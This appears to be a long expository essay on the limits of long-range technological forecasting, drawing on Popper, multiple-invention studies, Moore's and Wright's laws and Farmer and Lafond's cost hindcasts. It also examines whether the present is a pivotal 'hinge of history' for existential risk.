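# Whether technological progress is steady enough for long-run forecasts, and whether the present is unusually pivotal

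## The two questions and what would count as an answer

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and methods will be able to do, what they will cost and when they will arrive. Companies and governments mostly want forecasts that reach a few years ahead. People who study humanity's long-run prospects want a forecast horizon (how many years ahead a forecast reaches) of decades or centuries. They disagree about whether technology improves regularly enough to support one that long, because breakthroughs tend to come without warning.

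They also disagree about the present. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and the astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" through which technological civilisations must pass. The philosopher Toby Ord developed a similar idea in his book *The Precipice*. All three see humanity as being in a technological adolescence, in which it has gained dangerous powers before the maturity to use them safely and must survive until it matures. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the boldest version of the claim is probably false.

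We can't get far on the first question without specifying which quantity is being forecast, how far ahead, and how accurate the forecast has to be. For the second, we need to specify in what sense the present might be special.

### What a forecast can be about

The narrowest forecasts are of the cost or performance of a single product, such as the price of a solar panel or the number of components on a computer chip. These quantities have records, often yearly, that a forecaster can extend and later check. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, remarked that keeping up with Moore's law was getting more expensive, so the trend may hold only as long as research spending keeps rising.

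Forecasting the date of a specific invention is different, because there is no data series to extend. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. This is sensible, but almost any outcome is compatible with it. Judging whether a forecaster is good at this requires many such forecasts and their results.

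A third object is the growth of the whole economy. The total combines the effects of thousands of inventions, whose surprises partly cancel, so it could in principle grow smoothly even if nobody could have predicted any of them. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which was about $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), twice its level in 2000. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, where the figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Data like this can show little more than the broad shape of history. Even a correct forecast of the total would leave open which technologies produced it.

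Forecasts can also cover the social result, meaning what people do with their new abilities, and population shows how such forecasts can go wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation to past population figures and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. Their curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the United Nations put the population at about 8.2 billion in 2024. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as families had fewer children. Roodman points out that growth in economic output slowed much less, so a forecaster could have been roughly right about the economy and badly wrong about population.

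The 1960 equation was awkward for its critics because it worked for a while. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who dates the forecast's divergence from reality to around 1993, so anyone who checked it after thirty years would have found it accurate. The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, which suggests that the equation's long success was partly luck.

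Researchers usually test a forecasting method without waiting decades by running a hindcast, in which they give the method only the data up to some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. A useful answer about forecasting would therefore state what is being forecast, how far ahead, and how large the error typically is. A method that is usually within a factor of two over ten years might be good enough for a factory owner but useless to someone planning for the year 2200.

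### Jumps, changes of rate and two shapes of growth

A forecast based on a trend can fail in two ways. One is a jump in level. Suppose the price of a device falls by 10% a year until a new manufacturing process suddenly halves it, and then the 10% decline resumes. The jump equals about six and a half years of ordinary progress, and the old forecast will be too high by a factor of two at every later date.

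Now suppose that instead of jumping, the cost changes its rate of decline, from 10% a year to 20%, and stays at the new rate. The old forecast is about three times too high after ten years, 34 times after thirty, and 360 times after fifty. Yet the first year's difference is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Changes of rate are therefore a greater worry than jumps for anyone with a long horizon.

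A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one is worth at least 100 years. If a price had been falling by 1% a year, a sudden drop of 63% would count as large, but if it had been falling by 10% a year, it would have to drop to about 1/38,000 of its former level to qualify. A breakthrough in a fast-moving field can therefore be impressive and still barely change the trend.

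The shape of the trend matters too. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. A quantity that grows by 1% a year keeps doubling about every 70 years without ever reaching infinity.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level. If a quantity again starts at 1 and grows at 1% a year, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the rate is 2% when the quantity reaches 2 and 4% when it reaches 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. With each doubling, the total time gets closer to 100 years but never reaches it, so the quantity grows without limit as year 100 approaches. Before then, the quantity equals 100 divided by the number of years left until year 100.

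| Year | Exponential, 1% a year | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 2.4 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 | 100% |

Plotting the data can distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If growth is hyperbolic, 1 divided by the quantity falls in a straight line to zero. The physicist Victor Yakovenko applied this test to world population in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He found roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, when the population took about three thousand years to triple, and then a gradual acceleration. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled. From then until 2000, the inverse of population fell along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in 2030,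 four years from the date that von Foerster and his colleagues had given. After 2000 the points bend away from the line.

A hyperbolic curve fitted to population reaches infinity on a certain date. Population cannot be infinite, so the curve must stop working before then, but it doesn't show what will replace it. Yakovenko substituted a curve on which population peaks in 2030, using a mathematical device from quantum physics that stops the line from crossing zero. His curve fits past data closely, but this is weak evidence for the peak, because he built the peak into the form of the curve. Roodman concluded from his work on the economy that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable, and that the possible futures range from an economic explosion to a collapse.

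### Danger, pivotality and influence

People who say we live at a special time may mean that the period is dangerous, that it is pivotal, or that people in it have unusual influence. A dangerous period has a high risk of permanent catastrophe. A period is pivotal if its events do much to determine the long-run future, whether or not anyone at the time could know about or steer them. Influence, which MacAskill calls "influentialness", is how much expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time rather than investing it.

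MacAskill separates the last two with the example of a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time, but he has no unusual influence because he wouldn't know how to use extra food or helpers to improve the distant future.

Danger can also come without influence. In 1600, an asteroid collision or a supervolcanic eruption could have ended civilisation. Nobody knew of these hazards or could have done anything about them, so even a well-educated European would have had no influence over them, however likely they were.

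Danger and pivotality also don't have to go together. If the risk of extinction were high in this century and equally high in every later one, surviving this century would gain humanity little more than another hundred years of the same risk, so the period would be dangerous but not very pivotal. Now suppose several decent systems of government were competing just as a new technology was about to make the winner permanent. This would be a case of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and later people cannot change them. The period would be extremely pivotal, even though none of the possible outcomes would be a disaster.

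Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to whatever opportunities the present may offer for protecting the future, so MacAskill defines influence for a particular person at a particular time. His definition counts what someone could do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, but passed up a chance to talk him out of politics, was therefore highly influential.

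MacAskill chose the definition because it bears on whether to spend money on doing good now or invest it for successors to spend. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Successors may also know more. If we have a 60% chance of choosing the right project and they would have an 80% chance, that is a reason to leave the money to them, unless today's opportunities are so good that waiting would waste them. He therefore uses a very strong version of the hinge claim, that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

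Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, reads the hypothesis differently. He takes it to be that the current era is uniquely important for how well the rest of history goes, which is closer to pivotality, and he finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition. MacAskill had already acknowledged, in the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), that "most influential" combines how pivotal a moment is with how much we can do about it. This combined definition suits a donor but is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether this century matters more than others, because an argument against unusual influence can leave open the possibility that it does.

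### Existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) divides it into four classes based on technological maturity, a state in which humanity has close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity. It might survive but never reach maturity, for instance because it never recovers from a collapse. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismally and irreparably flawed. Or it might reach maturity without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards.

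The reason for treating such outcomes as a separate category comes from Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors' descendants could have another billion years on Earth. Bostrom calculated that a billion people at a time, over a billion years, comes to about 10 million billion lives of normal length.

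How much weight this should carry is disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) notes that how bad early extinction would be depends on contested views about whether it matters that future people come to exist, and about how to weigh happiness against suffering. Some hold that extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species. But Greaves suggests that even these critics would probably want a concept that covers cases such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

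These events are hard to recognise because they have to be permanent. Greaves observes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. We can't estimate the risk of extinction from historical frequencies either, because nobody can have lived through one. Any estimate of existential risk therefore has to rest on less direct evidence.

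### Where the two questions meet

Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, need an answer to both questions. Bostrom links most of the biggest existential risks to breakthroughs that may lie ahead in biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. If progress is fast, these breakthroughs will come sooner, perhaps within the lifetimes of people now living, which would support the view that the present is pivotal. Steady progress could still lead to a pivotal period. Even if the cost of engineering a virus fell along a regular curve, a small group would one day be able to afford it.

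Fast progress also makes long plans less reliable, because more will change over the next fifty years. This affects influence more than pivotality. A century can be pivotal even if nobody foresees its inventions, but influence depends on knowing what to do, and people who cannot tell which technologies are coming are to some extent in the hunter-gatherer's position.

A donor who invests because the future is hard to predict is still relying on a very long-range economic forecast. The 17,000-fold return assumes 5% a year for two centuries, whereas at 3% the fund grows about 370-fold. The donor is also relying on the survival of the institutions that hold the money.

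The evidence on forecasting starts with arguments about whether anyone can, in principle, foresee an invention. Price and performance series allow hindcasts, which test forecasting methods on past data, and the histories of individual technologies show how often breakthroughs have broken a trend. Economic history bears on how steady growth and research productivity (the improvement per unit of research effort) have been. Other evidence comes from the track record of long-range forecasters and from models of growth if machines take over research. On whether the present is unusually pivotal, researchers have estimates of existential risk and models that relate the risk in each period to how long humanity can expect to survive. They also argue from prior probabilities, meaning how likely a claim is before anyone weighs the specific evidence for it.

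## Arguments that inventions cannot be predicted in principle

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved something close to the claim that nobody can foresee an invention, even in principle. If that claim were true, there would be little point in studying price records or forecasters' past results. Popper's target was historicism, the view that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course, and he considered Marxism an example. He had developed his main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a 1957 preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

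### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that we cannot predict the course of history. His first premise was that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, which he thought even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept. His second was that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that no theory of history can predict events in the way theoretical physics does, and that historicism, which seeks such a theory, therefore fails.

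The argument depends mainly on its premise about knowledge. If a scientist could state today what her colleagues will discover next year, she would already have made the discovery. Popper thought this limit applied to machines as well as people, because no predictor can use scientific methods to work out its own future results. He allowed that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions, as economists try to do, but denied that they could predict developments that depend on new knowledge.

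The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1972), in *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*, likewise argued that nobody can predict social life as physicists predict physical events. He illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle. In doing so he has invented the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

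The story works because a wheel is so simple that describing one is most of the work of inventing it. Few modern inventions are that simple. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, gives the example of the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent in 1926 for a device similar to the transistor. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. His patent came to light when Bell Labs went to file its own in 1948. Anyone who had read it could have predicted the transistor two decades early without being able to make one, but could not have learned from it how long the wait would be.

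### Predicting a rate without predicting the discoveries

Popper's second premise is ambiguous, because predicting the growth of knowledge could mean predicting what people will discover or predicting how fast some measure of their success will rise. His argument shows that it is impossible to predict discoveries, at least in full detail, but it doesn't rule out predicting the rate.

An insurer is in a similar position. Suppose it covers 100,000 people, each with a 1% chance of dying this year. It cannot name any of the thousand or so who will die, but if the deaths are independent, it can be about 95% confident that there will be between 940 and 1,060 of them. Similarly, a chip company might expect its engineers to cut costs by about a fifth next year without knowing which of their hundreds of ideas will work. Both forecasts depend on the underlying rate staying the same. An epidemic would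 ruin the insurer's forecast, and a collapse in research spending might ruin the company's.

Long-run forecasts also assume that no single event will outweigh the rest. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb attacked this assumption in *The Black Swan* (2007), where he argued that a few rare, unforeseen events, including the computer, the internet and the laser, account for most of what matters in history. In his example, adding the tallest person in the world to a group of a thousand hardly changes the average height, but adding the richest person can make everyone else's money a negligible share of the total.

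The insurance example shows why this is a problem for forecasters. Suppose each of the 100,000 policies pays $1,000, so the insurer expects to pay about $1 million a year. Every year it also sells one $1 billion policy to somebody with the same 1% chance of dying. The yearly total will still be about $1 million in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year it will be about a thousand times larger. Thirty years of records would have a 74% chance of containing no payment on the big policy, and an analyst who saw only those yearly totals would think the business very steady.

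Taleb's claim threatens trend forecasts more than Popper's does, because it applies to rates of progress as well as to individual discoveries. But it is an empirical claim rather than a logical one. Only evidence can show whether progress in solar panels or computing depends on a few enormous advances or on thousands of small ones, and the answer may differ between technologies. Nuclear weapons look like one of Taleb's rare events, but one example can't show how common such events are.

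Popper also argued, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, that observing one unique process cannot tell us how it will develop. Someone who had watched a single caterpillar, however carefully, would have no reason to expect a butterfly. This argument is less of a problem for forecasts of battery prices, because many other products have price histories and forecasters can check how often those trends continued. It is much more of a problem for forecasts that extend gross world product into the future, as Roodman's did, because the world economy has only one history.

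### Whether inventions depend on single minds

People also doubt technological forecasts because they think inventions depend on rare individuals. If nobody else would have developed the theory of relativity had Einstein died in childhood, then the pace of progress depends on accidents that no statistics could smooth out. The main evidence against this view is that people often make the same discovery independently.

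In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the classic list of inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. Their 148 cases include the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected about 260 cases by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators focus on the problem. He noted that many people had reached this idea independently, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

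The length of such a list depends on what counts as the same discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term as cases where people independently arrive at a "similar" theory or invention, which leaves a lot to judgement. Ogburn and Thomas credited both Kant (1755) and Laplace (1796) with the hypothesis that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though Laplace's account was more detailed and came 41 years later. But they left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions were too different.

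Potter tried to measure how common multiple invention is by taking about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looking for rivals to each. He counted someone as a rival if they had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build it, or succeeded or come close. He found rivals of some kind for 105 inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock began developing only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In many other cases, Potter had to guess whether the inventors knew of each other's work.

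His figures are high, but they don't support the stronger claim in Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies are invented by two or more independent teams at about the same time. Lemley adds that the exceptions often come from accidents or mistakes in experiments. If so, forecasters would find these inventions the hardest to anticipate.

The rates are far lower for ordinary research. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, cites a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% of whom said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, he estimates that a project has about a 2.5% chance of being overtaken. A later study of structural biology found that separate teams had worked out the same or closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins. Clancy calculates a rate of only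 0.02% for American patents, based on 1,329 official decisions in disputes over who invented something first and 6.3 million successful applications.

Clancy reconciles the low rates with the famous examples by arguing that important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing a given idea, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so within twenty years. At 10% a year, a figure he uses only to illustrate an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. The calculation shows how the broad course of progress could be robust even if most of the details depended on particular people. He is most worried about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will be looking for them.

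These lists also include only inventions that somebody made. If an important device was possible in 1850 and nobody has thought of it yet, it cannot appear on any of them. So even if the lists show that the inventions we have rarely depended on one person, they can't establish that people find every important invention that is possible.

### Why the order and the date remain open

Evidence from divided scientific communities counts against the view that history follows a fixed schedule, even though independent invention may seem to support it. Kelly (2010) suggested that if technology converges as biological evolution does, replaying history would produce the same inventions in a very similar order. During the Cold War, however, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Clancy relates that Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for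 twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

An invention can take decades to arrive even when everyone can see what they want to invent. Potter counts more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his. A forecaster in 1786 could have correctly predicted the machine and still been wrong about the date by decades. Inventions also don't always arrive as soon as their components exist. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter notes that the scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

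Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture avoids these difficulties by leaving out dates. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so it would still hold if people gained a capability by a different method from the one they first thought of.

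Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research usually delays it without closing it off. Researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A government that refused to fund a technology would then delay its arrival but not prevent it.

He admits that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. People might also never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. Someone who accepts the conjecture might still expect research to end before it is complete, for instance because civilisation collapses.

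To use the conjecture, a forecaster has to know which technologies are possible. For this, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can yet build. This method can't determine whether every proposed technology is possible, but it lets people foresee some capabilities without first inventing the machines that provide them.

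The conjecture is nearly useless for planning by itself, because no delay could refute it. If a capability has not arrived by 2500, defenders of the conjecture can say that research has not gone on long enough. The conjecture also doesn't specify the order in which capabilities arrive, which may matter a great deal. A world that gets a vaccine before anyone can engineer the virus is much safer than one that gets them in the reverse order, though both end up with the same two capabilities. Bostrom accepts that the results may depend on the order of development. He also thinks someone could consistently accept the conjecture and believe that, if history were rerun, the industrial revolution would have come at a very different time, or there would have been only a slow trickle of inventions.

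### Which forecasts survive

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments rule out a complete forecast of what people will know in 2200 and what they will do as a result. They also count against any long-range forecast that assumes we have already thought of every important technology. That assumption is a bigger problem over two centuries than over ten years, because more of what happens will probably depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

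These arguments leave many other forecasts possible. Someone in 1940 could have extended a data series for the cost of doing a calculation, though not one for the price of transistors, which had not been invented. The cost series would have continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Forecasters can partly get around their ignorance of future inventions by forecasting what a technology does rather than how it works. They can also give a range of dates for a capability that physics appears to allow, or rule out capabilities that it forbids.

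Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argue, in a paper on nanotechnology that Bostrom discusses, that societies can prepare for the future without accurate predictions by learning from experience and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply later, and that assuming they will is itself a prediction. He also points out that forecasts do not always become less accurate over longer periods. For example, it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five.

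Whether technological progress can be forecast depends on which quantity we choose and how regularly it has changed. We cannot work out from the nature of knowledge alone whether the cost of computing will fall by 10% or 40% a year, or how wrong a thirty-year forecast of it is likely to be. Researchers can estimate the size of such errors by making forecasts from old cost data and comparing them with what happened later.

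## How well past cost and performance trends predicted later ones

Forecasters use two simple rules to project costs from past trends. Moore's law, in its general form, is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Gordon Moore's prediction was about computer chips, but others have applied the idea to products as different as beer and solar panels. Wright's law is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in a 1936 study of aeroplanes.

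The two rules suggest different causes for falling costs. If cost depends only on the date, nobody can make it fall faster, but if it falls because people learn by making things, a government could make solar panels cheaper by paying for more of them. Neither rule includes research spending, though sustaining Moore's law for chips has required more and more of it.

### Why the two rules usually agree

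Solar panels show why the rules are hard to tell apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that panel prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. At that rate, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, during which the price falls by 23%. So "11% a year" and "23% per doubling" describe the same record. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two descriptions must be equivalent whenever production grows and cost falls exponentially.

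Researchers can tell the two rules apart only in industries whose cumulative production has grown unevenly. These are rare, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. If a factory has made a million units and its output drops from 200,000 a year to 100,000, the total still grows by 10%. Lafond and colleagues found that magnesium output varied widely from year to year, but the growth of cumulative output was a third as variable. Across their 51 technologies, forecasts from the two rules were usually off in the same direction and by similar amounts.

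Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six rules predicted the later costs of 62 technologies from earlier data, using 10 to 39 years of records for each. The rules were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule by Goddard in which cost depends on yearly rather than cumulative production, and two combinations. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by Moore's law. One combination, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison, because the records were short and its extra parameter had mostly fitted noise.

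Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries besides computing, though at slower rates. Bill Gates had said that such improvement was rare and that computing had led people to expect too much.

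If production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the two. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior, but also work by Funk and Magee showing that some technologies improved a great deal with hardly any production. Lower costs may also cause higher production, since people buy more of a product when its price falls.

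Wright's law also has a practical drawback, because forecasters must predict production before they can predict the cost in a particular year. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies the law to space launch, assumes in its central scenario that the payload sent to orbit grows by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. The cost of launching a kilogram then falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. A statistical test suggested that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010, so by starting from that point the forecast assumes that a fairly recent change of rate will last.

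### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the forecast is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived how forecast errors should grow under Moore's law and tested the result against thousands of hindcasts. They used 53 technologies, after excluding 13 others that showed no statistically significant improvement.

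They worked with the natural logarithm of cost, which follows a straight line when cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Small changes in the logarithm are close to percentage changes in cost, so a fall of 0.10 in the logarithm means that cost fell by about 9.5%. They treated log cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock.

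Forecasters had usually drawn the best-fitting straight line through the data and extended it, which assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the forecaster applies the old rate of decline to the new price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

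For each hindcast, they estimated the drift from six consecutive yearly costs (five changes) and forecast every later year in the record. They then moved the window forward and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They chose a short window to leave more years for checking the forecasts, but a forecaster with a longer record should use all of it.

Forecast errors for different technologies are not directly comparable. Milk prices typically departed from their trend by about 2% a year, while DNA sequencing costs departed from theirs by more than a factor of two (0.83 in logs). Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the size of that technology's yearly shocks, and then by the amount errors should have grown over the forecast horizon. If a random walk describes the data well, the results should follow one bell-shaped distribution, whatever the technology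 or horizon. This let them pool 53 short records that would have been of little use separately.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ the horizon in years, and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift (which requires m + 1 yearly prices). The forecast error has two parts.

The first is the sum of the τ shocks between now and the target date. Each has variance K², so if they are independent, their sum has variance K²τ.

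The second part comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m past changes, and the average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimated drift by τ, so it multiplies any mistake by τ as well, and the variance by τ². This contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the whole error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

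The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift matters more than future shocks. The formula treats K as known. Estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for the short windows in the hindcasts but adds only 12% when m is 20.

A product that costs $100 today might have K = 0.15, m = 20 and a drift of −0.10 a year. These values are close to those for solar modules, except that the solar record is longer. At a horizon of 20 years, the variance is 0.15² × (20 + 400/20), or 0.9. The standard deviation is therefore 0.95 in logs, which is a factor of 2.6.

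| Years ahead | Central forecast | Predicted fall | One standard deviation | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.5 | $42 to $88 |
| 20 | $13.50 | 7.4-fold | factor of 2.6 | $5.20 to $35 |
| 50 | $0.67 | 148-fold | factor of 7.3 | $0.09 to $4.90 |

At five years, the typical error is nearly as large as the predicted fall, and there is a 9% chance that the product won't be any cheaper. That chance drops to 2% at twenty years and 0.6% at fifty. Over longer horizons, it is therefore easier to predict whether the product will get cheaper, but harder to predict by how much. At fifty years, the likely range runs from nine cents to almost five dollars, which might be precise enough for someone deciding whether to build a business around the product becoming cheap, but not for someone who has to budget for it.

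Most of the fifty-year error comes from the drift. Estimating it from twenty yearly changes leaves it uncertain by about 0.034, a third of its estimated size, which compounds to a factor of more than five over fifty years. The calculation still assumes that the true drift never changes. If the rate of decline halved after ten years, the product would cost about $5 in year 50 instead of 67 cents. The formula also sets no minimum for the cost of materials, so it allows prices to fall forever.

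### When bad years come together

Farmer and Lafond found that the actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied, although they grew with the horizon as expected. This is probably because of autocorrelation. A year in which costs fall less than usual tends to be followed by another such year, so good and bad years cancel out more slowly.

They allowed for this by letting each year's change include a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. Over long horizons and with long records, this multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They settled on θ = 0.63, which multiplies the variance by 1.9. In the example above, one standard deviation becomes a factor of 1.6 at five years, 3.6 at twenty and 15 at fifty. The chance that the product is no cheaper after twenty years rises from 2% to 6%.

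The size of the correction is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of θ from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the forecast errors. They got 0.63 by choosing the value that matched the errors they had already observed. It's still impressive that one value fitted all twenty horizons reasonably well, which wasn't guaranteed. In their version for Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues used 0.19, which multiplies the variance by about 1.4, though some of their attempts to match the errors gave 0.4.

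Farmer and Lafond found that using more years of data reduced forecast errors about as much as the theory implied, up to the 16 year-to-year changes tested in their main analysis. This is evidence that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because older data would have misled the forecaster if the rates had been drifting. But at horizons of more than eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

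Technologies that improved faster also had less regular progress. On the fitted line, a technology whose log price fell by 0.50 a year, as that of transistors did, had yearly shocks of about 0.40, compared with about 0.10 for one whose log price fell by 0.10 a year. Farmer and Lafond could think of no prior reason to expect this. The long-run price of a fast-improving technology is therefore harder to predict, even when there is little doubt that it will fall.

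### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

The costs of energy technologies that compete in the same market have followed very different trends. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of coal, after inflation, had stayed within a range of about a factor of three over 150 years with no long-run trend, and was about the same in their data as in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled since the early plants. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013.

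The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar panels flew on a satellite in 1958. Neither technology had a price record at the time. A forecaster who assumed that new energy technologies get cheaper at some typical rate would have been far too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were in fact too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

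There may be ways to tell such technologies apart in advance. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt attribute the differences among clean energy technologies largely to how complex the design is and how much customers need it customised. *Diffusion of clean technologies* (Dugoua and Noailly, 2026) similarly emphasises modularity, meaning construction from standard, repeatable units. Factories make millions of small, identical solar modules, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge construction project. This explanation is plausible, but researchers arrived at it after seeing which costs had fallen.

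A steady decline in cost can also reverse, as it did for building coal-fired power stations, which got cheaper for much of the twentieth century and then began getting more expensive around 1980. Cheaper construction alone could not have kept lowering the cost of coal power indefinitely, because fuel was about 40% of the total. Power stations already turned about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only have halved the fuel bill. An analyst could have seen this limit by breaking the cost into parts, but not by only extending the trend in the total.

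### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast solar module prices from 2013 to 2030. They used 33 yearly changes to estimate a decline of 0.10 a year, and they corrected for autocorrelation. Their formula gives a median of 15 cents per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars, and a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

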